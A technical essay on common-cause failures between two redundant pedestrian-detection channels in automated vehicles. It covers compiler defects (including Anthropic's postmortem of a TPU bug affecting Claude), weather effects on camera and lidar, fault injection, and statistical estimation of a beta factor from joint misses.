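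In 2025, a compiler defect degraded the answers of Claude, Anthropic's language model. *A Postmortem of Three Recent Issues* (McAllister, 2025) is the company's account of this bug and two unrelated ones that overlapped with it. To write text, Claude calculates a probability for every possible next token (a word or part of one), then chooses among the most likely. It calculated the probabilities with 16-bit numbers, but the compiler for Google's TPU chips converted some operations to 32 bits for speed. The operations could then have different results for which token was most likely, and that token was sometimes missing from the candidates.

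In December 2024, engineers added a workaround for one symptom. They removed it in late August 2025 while rewriting the code that chooses tokens, because they believed they had fixed the cause. Removing it exposed a deeper defect in a fast, approximate routine for finding the most likely tokens. For certain model configurations and batch sizes (the number of inputs a chip processes together), the routine sometimes returned completely wrong results. The same prompt could work once and fail the next time, and turning on debugging tools changed the behavior.

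Anthropic's benchmarks and safety evaluations did not capture the degradation that users reported. McAllister explains that Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes and that the evaluations were not sensitive enough. The same compiler defect affected Claude Haiku 3.5 and probably also Opus 3 and some of Sonnet 4. Anthropic replaced the approximate routine with an exact one that was slightly less efficient.

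A chatbot such as Claude can correct a strange word in its next sentence, but a vehicle that fails to detect a pedestrian may have no time to correct the error. The case also shows that a compiler defect may cause no errors until someone changes a different piece of code.

### Comparing each channel before and after conversion

The engineer should keep the trained network in its original framework and precision as a reference. The reference and the vehicle's version then process the same recordings, starting from raw sensor data so that the comparison includes preprocessing. The reference needs its own preprocessing code, because a shared routine would make the same mistake in both versions. For each encounter, software records whether a detection appeared or disappeared, how far its box moved and how close its score was to the threshold.

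This comparison needs no labels, so it can use far more recordings than an accuracy test. If conversion changes the result in one encounter in 10,000, a random sample of 30,000 encounters has a 95 percent chance of including at least one such case. The engineer should add scenes likely to expose defects, such as very close pedestrians, extreme sensor values and cases near the detection threshold. The engineer should exclude these added scenes from any estimate of how often the defects matter.

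Some differences are harmless noise. *Sirius-Tiamat* (2026) describes a study in which Blagojevich and Sunderland first measured how many answers changed when they switched or restarted the inference engine or altered the batch size. They then attributed to quantization only the changes beyond that number. For A and B, the engineer can get a similar baseline by running the unchanged vehicle software several times. But any changes in its detections between runs need their own explanation, since the baseline may include changes caused by a defect like Anthropic's.

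Choosing a numerical tolerance is harder. *When AllClose Fails* (2025) explains that once two versions differ by more than the tolerance, developers struggle to tell rounding error from a bug. Requiring exact agreement, where possible, avoids this problem. *Unlocking Stable On-Policy RL on TPU with Bitwise-Zero Train–Inference Mismatch* (Zhang, Chai and colleagues, 2026) reports making a language model's training and inference software calculate identical probabilities. A quantized network cannot exactly match the original, but engineers can still require exact agreement between two versions that should perform the same quantized arithmetic.

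The engineer then needs to compare the lists of changed encounters from A and B. Suppose conversion adds 30 misses to each channel in 100,000 encounters, and 12 of them occur in both channels. If the changes were independent, the expected overlap would be about 0.01, so the cause is probably either a shared defect or shared close calls. To tell which, the engineer can convert the networks one stage at a time. Louloudakis and Rajan did this with the ONNX optimizer, applying each of its 47 steps separately until they found the one that changed the output. The effect of a defect should appear at one stage and disappear when the engineer bypasses that stage, whereas close calls tend to flip after any small numerical change.

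A second toolchain provides another reference. If two toolchains produce the same quantized network and their outputs differ, at least one may be wrong. This comparison works best if the toolchains share little code. Both will produce the same wrong output if they start from the same faulty exported file.

Developers should repeat the comparison after every update to the compiler, runtime libraries, drivers, settings or preprocessing code. At least one run should use the vehicle's chip, its batch size and the release build without debugging tools. Otherwise, a defect like the one in Claude's software might not appear during the test.

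### What tool qualification shows

Tool qualification is a documented argument that a development tool is dependable enough for a particular use. Under ISO's road-vehicle standard, developers ask whether a fault in the tool could introduce an error into the product or hide one, and how likely they are to prevent or detect it. They use the answers to assign a tool confidence level from 1 to 3. Level 1 tools need no qualification, but for levels 2 and 3, developers can point to earlier use, assess how the supplier developed the tool, test it against its requirements, or choose one developed under a safety standard.

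A qualified compiler is less likely to contain a serious defect, but qualification covers only a particular version, configuration and use. The evidence for qualification can also be weak for the defects that matter here. Long use of PyTorch's compiler did not remove its silent errors, and the compiler-testing tools found only a third of those in the benchmark. If developers instead claim level 1 because a later comparison would detect any error, safety depends on how sensitive that comparison is.

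Qualification also does not establish whether A and B fail together. A perfect compiler preserves a network's blind spots, and a qualified compiler with one remaining defect can still introduce that defect into both channels. The toolchain row in the dependency matrix should therefore stay marked as shared.

### One toolchain or two

Suppose each toolchain has a 10 percent chance of containing an undetected defect that causes missed pedestrians. If both channels share one toolchain, the chance that both have a defect is 10 percent. With two independent toolchains, that chance falls to 1 percent, and even then the defects would probably affect different encounters. But the chance that at least one channel has a defect rises to 19 percent. If the defects cause false alarms instead, using separate toolchains makes unnecessary braking more likely, because either channel can stop the vehicle.

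Two toolchains with different names may also share software, and a checklist that gave credit for different product names would not detect this. Louloudakis and Rajan point out that the ONNX Simplifier, another popular tool, is built on the optimizer they tested. When PyTorch's compiler targets CPUs, it passes its output to the general-purpose compilers GCC or Clang, and a rival compiler could do the same.

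Maintenance takes time away from testing. Anthropic runs Claude on three kinds of chip, and McAllister reports that the bugs produced different symptoms on each platform, which made the causes harder to find. InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025) quotes an engineer at Google DeepMind who wondered whether the flexibility was worth the slower development.

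For A and B, the better first step is to keep one toolchain in the vehicle and use a second one as a reference during testing. This can expose many defects in the first without adding the second one's defects to the vehicle. Shipping two toolchains makes more sense if the channels already run on different chips that need different compilers, or if the comparison keeps showing shared changes that the developers cannot explain.

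## Weather, lighting and sensor degradation

Channels A and B would be exposed to the same fog even if they had separate backbones, labels and toolchains. *SARFusion* (2026) points out that weather and light often affect a whole scene, whereas distance, obstructions and local sensor faults may affect single objects. One fog bank can therefore make every pedestrian on a street harder for both channels to detect.

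### How conditions affect each sensor

A camera collects light that objects reflect, so it needs a light source, clear air and a clean lens. Lidar and radar send out their own signals and detect the echoes. Lidar uses laser light, which water droplets and snowflakes scatter much as they scatter visible light. Automotive radar uses radio waves about 4 millimeters long, which pass through fog almost undisturbed.

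In fog, the losses of the camera and the lidar depend on the same quantity, the extinction coefficient σ, which describes how much light the fog removes per meter. For a pedestrian at distance r,

share of image contrast that remains = e^(−σr)

share of the lidar echo that remains = e^(−2σr)

The lidar formula has a factor of two because the pulse crosses the fog twice. Visibility, conventionally the distance at which contrast falls to 2 percent, is 3.912/σ. If visibility is 100 meters, a pedestrian 50 meters away keeps 14 percent of the contrast in the camera image, and the lidar echo keeps 2 percent of its strength. At 25 meters, the figures are 38 and 14 percent. Detection range also depends on the lens, the laser and the network, but denser fog makes both A and B more likely to miss distant pedestrians.

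Rain on a camera lens bends light and hides parts of the image, while drops in the air weaken some lidar echoes and create false ones. Spray behind a truck has similar effects and can leave dirt on both sensors. Precipitation is the lidar limitation researchers report most often, according to the review in *Benchmarking LiDAR Sensors for Development and Evaluation of Automotive Perception* (2020), and the uncertainty it causes grows with distance.

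The table combines these effects with those that *Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles* lists for each sensor.

| Condition | Camera | Lidar | Radar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rain | drops on lens, less contrast | weaker and false echoes | water film on cover |
| Fog | less contrast | weaker echoes | little effect |
| Snow | hidden objects, covered lens | false echoes, covered window | snow or ice on cover |
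| Spray | hidden objects, dirty lens | false echoes, dirty window | water or dirt on cover |
| Low sun | glare | some stray points | little effect |
| Darkness | too little light | no effect | no effect |
| Dirt | blind spots | blind spots | weaker signal |
| Aging | scratched lens, dead pixels | weaker laser, worn scanner | weaker amplifier |

Darkness is the only condition in the table that clearly affects A and B differently. A radar channel would help most in fog, which weakens both camera and lidar, and less when snow or dirt covers all three sensors. Sensors usually age at different rates, but salt and moisture can damage all the sensor housings on a vehicle over the same winters.

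### Lost signals and unfamiliar signals

A detector can miss a pedestrian in heavy rain for two reasons. The rain may have removed so much information from the sensor data that no network could find the person. Or the person may still be recognizable in the data, but the network learned from so few rainy scenes that it treats the person as background.

More training can correct the problem only if the sensor signal is still usable. If the signal is gone, developers can heat or clean the sensor, add a sensor that works differently, or make the vehicle slow down. If the signal is usable, they can collect more recordings in rain or add simulated rain to existing ones, preferably with a different generator for each channel.

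An engineer can start to separate the two by showing people the recordings of each joint miss. For lidar, they should view the points in three dimensions and count how many fall on the pedestrian. Suppose A and B both miss 40 pedestrians in a rain test. People can recognize 25 of them in the camera images and another five only in the lidar data. At least one channel could in principle learn to detect each of these 30, and a 1oo2 system needs only one channel to do so. Training is unlikely to help with the other ten.

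This check is imperfect because a network can sometimes use a faint pattern that people overlook. Retraining gives better evidence. If the developers add rainy recordings to A's training data and A's misses in a separate rain test fall sharply, a lack of rainy training data caused much of the problem.

Published robustness tests often mix the two causes. *Evaluating the Impact of Weather-Induced Sensor Occlusion on BEVFusion* (Kumar, Brophy and colleagues, 2025) tested a public network without retraining it on degraded data. Part of the measured drop in performance may therefore come from unfamiliar input, and training on degraded data would reduce that part.

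### Stationary objects and shared assumptions

Two sensors can also share a weakness even when both receive a good signal. Werling and colleagues give the example of stationary objects, which both radar and lidar algorithms sometimes fail to separate from the background. This can happen in good weather.

A radar can easily detect a stationary car, but it also receives echoes from bridges and signs above the road, which its software can misclassify as obstacles. *Systematic Categorization of Influencing Factors on Radar-Based Perception* (2021) explains that, to avoid braking for a bridge, the software often ignores stationary objects unless it has previously detected them moving. This reduces false alarms but can cause the software to miss a stationary car.

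Lidar measures height better than most automotive radar, so bridges cause it fewer problems. It can still struggle to separate a person from a hedge they are standing against, because the lidar points from the two touch. A walking person is easier to separate because their points move together and the hedge's do not. If the lidar software relies on this movement, radar and lidar are both more likely to miss someone who stands still, even though one uses radio waves and the other light.

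In BMW's simplified two-out-of-three design, the system fails if radar and lidar both miss an object, even if the camera works perfectly. Engineers should check whether network A or B uses several frames to detect movement. A channel that judges each frame separately would offer some protection against this weakness.

Using different types of sensors still helps. Ding, Kuang and colleagues (2026) observed in *Multi-Modal Decouple and Recouple Network for Robust 3D Object Detection* that camera and lidar data can both reveal an object's category, position and size, and that bad conditions do not always destroy this information in both sensors at once. Fog, for example, blurs the camera image but weakens lidar echoes mainly at long distances. A nearby pedestrian may therefore remain clear in the lidar data while appearing only as a gray shape in the camera image.

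### When one degraded sensor spoils a fused result

Many vehicles feed camera and lidar data into one network, so they have only one channel. Mud on the camera lens can then affect the only output the vehicle receives. *Sensors, Safety Models and A System-Level Approach* (2020) points out this weakness.

Ding and colleagues explain how this happens. The network converts each sensor's data into features on a shared map of the surroundings, then merges the two sets. If the lidar window is dirty, its features may indicate an empty road and outweigh the camera's evidence of a pedestrian. With separate channels under the 1oo2 rule, channel A could still make the vehicle brake, although, as usual, this rule would cause more false alarms.

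Kumar and colleagues measured the effect on nuScenes by blurring parts of the camera images with patterns of real lens dirt and removing lidar points at random. The table gives average precision, in percent, with moderate camera occlusion and with lidar occlusion, which was heavy in the lidar-only test.

| Network input | Clean data | Camera occluded | Lidar occluded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Camera only | 35.6 | 20.9 | 35.6 |
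| Lidar only | 64.7 | 64.7 | 34.1 |
| Both, fused | 68.5 | 65.7 | 50.1 |

The camera-only network lost 41 percent of its score and the lidar-only network 47 percent. The fused network lost only 4 percent when the camera was dirty but 27 percent when the lidar was, so it depended mainly on the lidar. In both cases, its average score was higher than that of a network that used only the clean sensor, but it may still have missed individual pedestrians whom the single-sensor network would have found.

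These figures cover one occluded sensor at a time. Adding the two losses would not correctly predict the effect of fog, because the fused network scored well largely by relying on whichever sensor still worked. If fog degrades both sensors, the network has less usable data to compensate with.

Benchmarks differ in whether they corrupt camera and lidar data together. In *Post Fusion Bird's Eye View Feature Stabilization for Robust Multimodal 3D Detection* (2026), the controlled tests corrupt either all six camera images or the lidar data and leave the other sensor's data clean. They measure how well a network copes with one failed sensor, but cannot reveal failures with a common cause. *Can BEV Perception Gracefully Degrade under Sensor Failures?* (2026) simulates fog, rain, snow and sunlight, which alter both camera and lidar data, and night, which alters only the camera images.

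Results suggest that corruption affecting both sensors limits how much fusion can help. *MambaFusion* (2026) reports an average precision of 74.9 percent on clean data and 68.5 percent across 20 kinds of corruption. It scored 1.7 points higher than RoboFusion, an earlier network, in rain but 1.9 points lower in snow. The paper attributes the snow result to the degradation of both sensors. However, this comparison does not show how much either network's score fell in snow, and the 68.5 percent figure also includes corruptions that affect only one sensor.

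None of these scores gives β for A and B, because they measure the output of a fused network rather than the misses that two separate detectors share. There appear to be no public counts of joint misses by separate camera and lidar detectors in real bad weather, so the developers of A and B would have to collect their own.

### Faults that cross sensors

The taxonomy in *Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles* groups faults by origin instead of by sensor. Its five categories are hardware, environment, calibration, software, and combinations of these. Grouping by origin helps an engineer find coupling factors, because one origin can cause faults in several sensors.

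Software in each sensor processes the signal before any neural network receives it. A failed camera driver may keep repeating the last good image, which looks normal. A timing fault may deliver old data. At ten frames per second, a delay of eight frames is 0.8 seconds, during which a vehicle at 50 kilometers per hour travels 11 meters. If A and B use the same clock, one timing fault can delay both.

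Delays of this kind can cause crashes. In *Injecting Hallucinations in Autonomous Vehicles*, Nascimento, Shimanuki and colleagues (2026) ran 18,356 simulations of a vehicle crossing an intersection without traffic lights. In about half of the simulations, they altered what the vehicle's perception system reported. Delayed reports significantly increased the odds of a collision, as did missed objects and blind regions.

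A cracked lens may cause little trouble until moisture enters the crack and scatters the light. A worn lidar scanner may work well enough in clear air but in fog leave shifting blind spots that are hard to distinguish from ordinary changes in the scene. Detectors designed for single faults may miss these combinations of wear and weather.

Suppose B can detect a pedestrian 40 meters away as long as it receives at least half the usual number of points. Wear removes 30 percent of the points, and fog removes 40 percent of the rest. B could still detect the pedestrian after either loss alone, but together they leave only 42 percent of the points, which is too few. The same fog blurs A's image, so when A misses the pedestrian, wear in B can cause both to miss.

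Separate teams can also miss the risk from such combinations if each applies a different safety standard. ISO 26262 covers malfunctions such as a worn scanner, while ISO 21448 covers performance limits such as poor detection in fog, so each team may judge its half of the problem acceptable. The taxonomy pairs known single faults, so it shows which combinations could happen but not how often they do.

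### Listing and screening the conditions

The test plan for A and B should start with the vehicle's operational design domain, the conditions in which its developers intend it to drive itself. For each condition, engineers should record how severe it can become, how often it occurs and which sensors it affects. They should include combinations, such as rain at night, and local conditions, such as road salt or dust from a quarry.

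Werling and colleagues then screen the factors with experiments on a test track, using a low and a high level of each. They keep a factor with a weak effect if it influences several redundant channels, and call it a "coupling factor". Such a factor can increase joint misses proportionally more than it increases each channel's own misses. For example, if light rain raises the miss rate of each of two channels from 1 to 2 percent, and misses are independent within each kind of weather, joint misses rise from one to four in 10,000.

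A factor may also matter only in combination with another. In an example with invented data, Werling and colleagues compare two test plans with four factors. Changing one factor at a time took 100 runs and missed an interaction between the host vehicle's speed and the angle of the obstructing vehicle. Testing all 16 combinations six times each took 96 runs and found it. For A and B, the same approach could reveal that rain and darkness together cause far more misses than one would expect from their separate effects.

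Rain also affects parts of the vehicle outside both channels. Werling and colleagues point out that rain shortens detection distances and makes the road slippery, so late detections happen more often when the vehicle needs more room to stop. A model that treats rain and road friction as independent could underestimate the risk.

A similar mistake is easy to make when analysts score sensors separately. Ferreira and Fallahi (2026), in *From Safety-Driven Redundancy to Value-Driven Architecture*, rate each sensor's contribution to a task from 0 to 1 and combine two ratings a and b as

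combined rating = 1 − (1 − a)(1 − b)

A camera rated 0.8 and a lidar rated 0.9 have a combined rating of 0.98. If heavy snow lowers their ratings to 0.3 and 0.4, the combined rating falls to 0.58, but an analyst who lists snow only as a camera problem will calculate 0.93. Ferreira and Fallahi stress that the rule for combining ratings is not a probability model and that analysts must model correlated degradation separately.

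### Synchronized tests

Channels A and B must face the same encounter at the same moment, because testing the camera in one storm and the lidar in another would give each channel's miss rate but not how often both miss at once. Werling and colleagues schedule some track tests to match the weather and store the raw sensor data so that they can run later software versions on the same recordings.

The correct labels must come from a source other than the two sensors, because annotators cannot mark a pedestrian whom fog hides from both. On a test track, engineers can place dummies at surveyed positions. On public roads, they could add a roadside sensor near the crossing, or check whether a pedestrian who appears later must already have been within range.

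The engineer should then count misses separately for each condition and check whether the channels' misses are still dependent within that condition. Suppose A misses 80 of 1,000 dummies in truck spray, B misses 50, and both miss the same 20. If the misses were independent, we would expect both channels to miss only about four of the same dummies. The spray may have been denser in some runs than in others, or the channels may share another weakness, such as a tendency to miss small dummies. Measuring the spray during each run would help distinguish these explanations.

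### Injecting faults into both channels

Some conditions are too rare or dangerous to record, so engineers add simulated faults to ordinary recordings. They should run each encounter four times: without faults, with a fault in sensor A, with a fault in sensor B, and with faults in both. If joint misses rise only in the last case, each sensor was compensating for the other.

Tian, Ding and colleagues (2025) used a similar comparison in *Testing the Fault-Tolerance of Multi-sensor Fusion Perception in Autonomous Driving Systems* to test Baidu's Apollo driving system. They simulated damage and environmental disturbances in cameras and lidar, such as raindrops on a lens or a misaligned lidar. To exclude dangerous behavior that would have occurred anyway, they ran each scenario with and without the fault. They reproduced more than 60 percent of the resulting safety violations on a real vehicle,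 which supports the method but leaves the rest unconfirmed.

The toolkit released with *Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles* contains 41 fault routines for cameras, 27 for lidar and 26 for radar. It processes each sensor's data separately, so engineers have to match the timing and severity of faults across sensors. The severity levels are not calibrated against physical measurements, so "severe" fog in the camera images may not correspond to "severe" fog in the lidar data. It is better to choose one visibility value and calculate the effects on both sensors from it.

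Simulated weather can leave out much of what makes real weather a common cause of failure. Kumar and colleagues removed lidar points evenly across the scene, although real fog weakens distant echoes most. A simulation that adds raindrops to the image and removes lidar points independently will also leave out the spray that hides the same pedestrian from both sensors. It usually doesn't change the pedestrians either. In real rain, people carry umbrellas, pull up hoods and run, and their wet clothes may reflect laser light differently. Engineers should therefore compare the simulation with recordings from real storms, and check that it reproduces how often both channels miss together as well as each channel's miss rate.

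### Restricting operation where both channels degrade

If tests show that a condition causes too many joint misses and neither training nor sensor cleaning helps, the vehicle should drive more slowly in that condition or not drive itself at all. In heavy rain, for example, Werling and colleagues say the vehicle can slow down, ask the driver to take over, or maneuver to a safe state. Ferreira and Fallahi treat this choice as part of the design, because continuing at reduced performance needs more working equipment than stopping safely.

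The required speed depends on the distance at which at least one channel still detects pedestrians reliably. If that distance is 25 meters, and the vehicle takes one second to react and then slows by 5 meters per second every second, it can stop in time from about 42 kilometers per hour. If a wet road reduces the braking to 3 meters per second every second, the limit is about 35 kilometers per hour.

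The vehicle must also detect that it has entered such conditions. A network that misses a pedestrian in fog may give the same output as it would for an empty road, so a lack of detections does not indicate a problem. A separate rain sensor, a visibility measurement, or a sudden drop in lidar echoes from the road surface would be a more useful warning. Engineers should include the chosen monitor in the tests with both channels degraded, because mud that covers the camera and lidar may cover the rain sensor too.

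## Estimating a beta factor from test data

Suppose test vehicles with both sensors drive where and when customers will drive, and record 100,000 encounters with pedestrians. Both networks process every recording. Channel A misses 400 pedestrians and channel B misses 500, including 120 that both miss.

| | B misses | B detects | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A misses | 120 | 280 | 400 |
| A detects | 380 | 99,220 | 99,600 |
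| Total | 500 | 99,500 | 100,000 |

The 1oo2 system fails in the 120 encounters in the top left cell. If the engineer had tested the channels on separate recordings, they would know only the totals of 400 and 500, which allow anywhere from 0 to 400 joint misses. Chen and May (2014) likewise point out in *A Diversity Model Based on Failure Distribution* that how often each of two programs fails does not determine how often both fail. The table's accuracy also depends on the test labels, which must include the people both channels missed.

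### Four measures from one table

If the channels failed independently, they would share 100,000 × 0.004 × 0.005 = 2 misses. The test found 60 times as many. The engineer can express this dependence in four ways:

P(B misses | A misses) = 120/400 = 0.30

P(A misses | B misses) = 120/500 = 0.24

ρ = (0.0012 − 0.00002) / √(0.004 × 0.996 × 0.005 × 0.995) ≈ 0.27

joint misses / average misses per channel = 120/450 ≈ 0.27

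The two conditional probabilities differ because B misses more people, so the same 120 make up a smaller share of its misses. Multiplying each probability by the miss rate of the channel it is conditioned on gives the joint failure probability, 0.0012 (0.30 × 0.004 or 0.24 × 0.005). Multiplying 0.30 by B's miss rate instead gives 0.0015, which is 25% too high.

Dividing by the average, 450, gives a single β of 27 percent for both channels, which is a reasonable compromise because the two miss rates are close. ρ is almost equal to β, as it usually is when misses are rare.

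### Intervals and related encounters

If A's 400 misses are independent events, the usual 95 percent interval for the share that B also makes is

0.30 ± 1.96 × √(0.30 × 0.70 / 400) = 0.30 ± 0.045

or about 26 to 34 percent. For β, the engineer can start from the 780 encounters in which at least one channel missed. Both missed in a share s of 15.4 percent of these, plus or minus 2.5 points. Since β = 2s/(1 + s), the interval for β is 23 to 30 percent.

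These intervals are too narrow if the misses are related. *Bayesian Test Design for Reliability Assessments of Safety-Relevant Environment Sensors* (Berk, Kroll and colleagues, 2017) distinguishes two time scales. Low sun or a poorly reflecting object affects a sensor for a few seconds and causes errors in several consecutive measurements. Weather changes the error rate for minutes or hours. Counting by encounter removes most of the short-term effect but not the effect of weather, because one rainy evening can include dozens of encounters.

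The bootstrap can calculate an interval for β that accounts for the grouping of frames into encounters. A computer draws 100,000 encounters at random from the test, allowing repeats, and recalculates β. It does this perhaps 10,000 times, and the middle 95 percent of the results form the interval. All the frames of an encounter must stay together, because if each missed encounter had 50 frames and the computer drew frames separately, the interval around the 30 percent estimate would be about seven times too narrow.

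If encounters from the same drive resemble each other, the computer should draw whole drives. Suppose A's 400 misses come from 40 drives, ten per drive, and B's results on the misses within a drive have a correlation of 0.3. The variance of the estimate grows by a factor of 1 + (10 − 1) × 0.3 = 3.7, so the 400 misses provide about as much information as 108 independent ones, and the interval widens to between 21 and 39 percent.

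### Splitting the counts by condition

Weather and darkness could explain some of the joint misses, so the engineer divides the same encounters into two groups.

| | Clear day | Night or rain |
|---|---|---|
| Encounters | 90,000 | 10,000 |
| A misses | 100 | 300 |
| B misses | 150 | 350 |
| Both miss | 6 | 114 |
| Joint misses if independent | 0.2 | 10.5 |
| B misses, given A misses | 6% | 38% |

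If the channels failed independently within each condition, they would share about 11 misses. That is nine more than the 2 predicted without allowing for the condition, but far fewer than the 120 observed. The nine extra joint misses are a real effect of shared conditions, so the engineer should leave them in β, but the other 109 need a further explanation.

The 114 joint misses may arise because "night or rain" covers both a light drizzle and a downpour in the dark. For this to explain them by itself, all the misses in the group would have to fall within about 920 equally hard encounters, since 300 × 350 / 920 ≈ 114. An engineer could look for such a cluster, perhaps in heavy spray at night. If the joint misses are scattered across many kinds of weather but often involve scooter riders, the labels are a likelier cause. Finer groups may not remove the dependence. The image classifiers in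 *Does Redundancy in AI Perception Systems Help* still made correlated errors within groups of images that were similarly uncertain.

The split also shows how the result would change with the operating profile. If 30 percent of encounters happened at night or in rain instead of 10 percent, joint misses would nearly triple, from 120 to 347 per 100,000 encounters, although the share of A's misses that B also makes would rise only from 30 to 35 percent. If the vehicle drove itself only on clear days, there would be about seven joint misses per 100,000 encounters. This estimate is much less certain than the total because it is based on only six joint misses. The 95 percent interval for the share of A's misses that B also makes on clear days runs from about 3 to 12 percent.

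### When the test finds no joint misses

Suppose A misses m pedestrians and B detects all of them. If B would miss a fraction β of such people in the long run, the probability of this result is (1 − β)^m. The 95 percent upper limit is the value of β that makes this probability 5 percent:

(1 − β)^m = 0.05, so β ≈ 3/m

If B shares none of A's 100 misses, β could still be 3 percent. Showing that β is below 1 percent takes about 300 misses by A if B shares none of them, or about 474 if B shares one. The bootstrap doesn't help when a test has no joint misses, because every resample also has none, so the interval runs from zero to zero.

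This test needs more encounters when the channels are better. Collecting 300 misses takes about 75,000 encounters if A misses one pedestrian in 250, and about 3 million if it misses one in 10,000. The 300 misses must also be independent. If they come from 30 drives and each drive in effect counts as one miss, the upper limit is closer to 10 percent.

The required number of misses also depends on the confidence level. Betschinske, Schrimpf and colleagues (2025) note in *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* that ISO 21448 does not prescribe a level and uses 67 percent in its example. At that level, 110 misses would be enough to support a β below 1 percent, but a pair with a β of exactly 1 percent would pass a third of the time.

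Extending a test that is about to fail is a subtler problem. Suppose developers plan to stop at 300 misses, find one joint miss, and continue to 474 in the hope of finding no more. A pair with a β of exactly 1 percent then has a 7.5 percent chance of passing instead of 5 percent. Betschinske and colleagues describe sequential tests, which let developers check results as they arrive. Developers must set the stopping rules for these tests in advance and base them on values at least as strict as the safety requirement.

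Test data can contain no evidence of dependence without showing that failures are independent. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) gives this example of evidence from a million miles of driving: "Sensor failures have been observed to be independent with 90% confidence." If one sensor failed 23 times in that distance and the other never failed with it, β could still be almost 10 percent at that confidence level. A reviewer would learn more from an upper limit on β and the number of failures used to calculate it.

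Chen and May propose a way to study pairs that rarely fail. They plant faults in each program, record which inputs then cause failures, and calculate how often the two sets of failures would overlap. For A and B, developers could do something similar by removing some training labels. The result would depend on how closely the planted faults resemble the real ones, so it could help developers choose where to test but could not replace a count of joint misses.

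### Why a low correlation is expensive to prove

Independent channels need far less testing, but Gottschalk and colleagues showed that proving the channels sufficiently independent uses up most of the saving. Suppose the developers may accept one missed pedestrian in a million. If they test the whole system and it never fails, they need N encounters such that

(1 − 0.000001)^N ≤ 0.05, so N ≈ 3 million

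If the channels are independent, each is allowed to miss one pedestrian in 1,000. Gottschalk and colleagues test each channel at 97.5 percent confidence so that the two results together have at least 95 percent. Each channel must complete about 3,700 encounters without a miss. The total of 7,400 is about 1/400 of the number needed to test the whole system.

The saving disappears if the errors are even slightly correlated. When each channel's failure probability p is small, the earlier equation for joint failures reduces to

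P(both fail) ≈ ρp + p²

When p is 0.001, the second term is one in a million. A correlation of 0.01 makes the first term ten in a million, so the pair fails 11 times as often as the developers may accept. The first term is no larger than the second only if ρ is at most p, which is 0.001.

The developers then have to show that ρ is this small. In the best case, the true correlation is zero and the test also gives zero. The estimate of ρ from N encounters then has a standard error of about 1/√N, and its confidence interval must fit between −p and p:

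z/√N ≤ p, so N ≥ z²/p²

Here z is the number of standard errors in the interval, 1.96 for a two-sided 95 percent interval, so z² is 3.84. The failure probability that the developers may accept for the whole system is p², or one in a million. Dividing z² by p² gives an N of 3.84 million encounters. The paper lists 2.71 for z², the value for a one-sided limit, which gives 2.7 million. With either value, the developers need about as many encounters as they would to test the whole system directly.

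The formula treats the estimate of ρ as normally distributed, which is a rough approximation when joint failures are so rare. But the rule for zero joint misses gives the same result. Showing that β is below 0.001 requires 3,000 misses by A. At one miss per 1,000 pedestrians, that takes 3 million encounters.

Gottschalk and colleagues also estimated how much data is needed to show that automated driving is safer than human driving. Under their most favorable assumptions, testing the whole perception system would take 1.5 trillion labeled frames, which would cost about 1.2 trillion euros to label. Two independent channels would reduce this to 52 million frames and about 40 million euros. With a correlation of 0.01, it rises to 37 billion frames and almost 29 billion euros. These are 2021 estimates based on human annotators. Cheaper labeling would lower all the costs without changing their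 ratios.

### The case for validating channels separately

The driver-assistance company Mobileye argues that redundancy greatly reduces the amount of test data it needs. It builds one subsystem that drives with cameras alone and another that uses radar and lidar. Mobileye's *True Redundancy* states that tens of thousands of hours of data are enough to validate one subsystem, compared with hundreds of millions for a system that fuses its sensors early. Mobileye describes the overall probability of missing a critical object as the product of the two subsystems' probabilities of missing it.

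Intel's *Sensors, Safety Models and A System-Level Approach* works from a target of one dangerous sensing failure in 10 million hours. It calculates that if two subsystems each fail once in 10,000 hours and their failures are independent, both fail together once in 100 million hours. It estimates that 100 vehicles could demonstrate the 10,000-hour figure in a few months.

With a β of 5 percent, the same two subsystems would fail together once in 200,000 hours, 50 times as often as the target allows. To meet the target, β would have to be 0.1 percent or less. Showing this would take 3,000 failures of one subsystem, none of them shared with the other. At 10,000 hours per failure, that is 30 million hours of driving, the same time it would take to test the complete system against the target.

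The result of the calculation in hours also depends on the unit of time. Multiplying hourly probabilities gives the chance that both subsystems fail within the same hour. If the paper had used minutes, the same subsystems would seem to fail together once in 6 billion hours instead of once in 100 million. Counting by encounter avoids this problem because both channels face the same pedestrian.

The technical argument for separate validation appears in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (2017), and it allows for some dependence. Two subsystems are "one side c-approximate independent" if

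P(both fail) ≤ c × P(first fails) × P(second fails)

The paper considers three subsystems that vote by majority. Each has a probability of at most p of a dangerous miss and at most p of a dangerous false alarm. The probability that the vote produces either error is then at most 6cp². The paper concludes that if c is small, about 100,000 examples per subsystem can replace a billion examples for the whole system.

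For A and B, c is 60. Since c is roughly β/p, it grows as p shrinks if β stays the same. If A and B each improved until they missed one pedestrian in 100,000, and β were still 27 percent, c would be 27,000. If c instead stayed at 60 as the channels improved, the dependence would be manageable, because making p about eight times smaller would compensate for it. A value of c measured on today's detectors therefore cannot support a claim about much better ones.

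The paper's argument for a small c is based on sensor physics. In fog, according to the paper, a camera may miss objects, while lidar is more likely to report false ones caused by particles in the air, and these false obstacles would make the vehicle drive slowly. But fog also weakens the lidar echo from a real pedestrian, and the physical differences between the sensors don't protect against failures caused by a shared labeling guideline or backbone.

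Mobileye's *Autonomous-Vehicle Safety Demands True Redundancy* (2020) describes two development fleets, one with only cameras and one with only radar and lidar. Data from such fleets can show whether each subsystem drives well by itself, but cannot fill in the top left cell of the table because no vehicle carries both subsystems.

Other work supports a weaker form of the claim. Berk and colleagues calculated that road-testing redundant sensors is feasible when the sensors' errors are only weakly dependent. According to Betschinske and colleagues, ISO 21448 also allows developers to derive a separate target for each channel, provided that the developers first analyze the channels' independence or include their dependence in the statistical model. The disagreement is therefore mainly about whether developers can assume weak dependence, and the errors shared by the networks tested so far suggest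 they cannot.

Separate tests are still useful for checking each channel's miss rate after an update, and developers can recount the joint misses on stored recordings from both sensors.

### Adding difficult encounters

A test that follows the operating profile consists mostly of easy encounters. In the example, clear days account for 90 percent of the encounters but only six of the 120 joint misses. If the developers instead recorded 50,000 encounters on clear days and 50,000 at night or in rain, they would expect about 573 joint misses at the same miss rates, which would overstate how often joint misses occur in normal driving.

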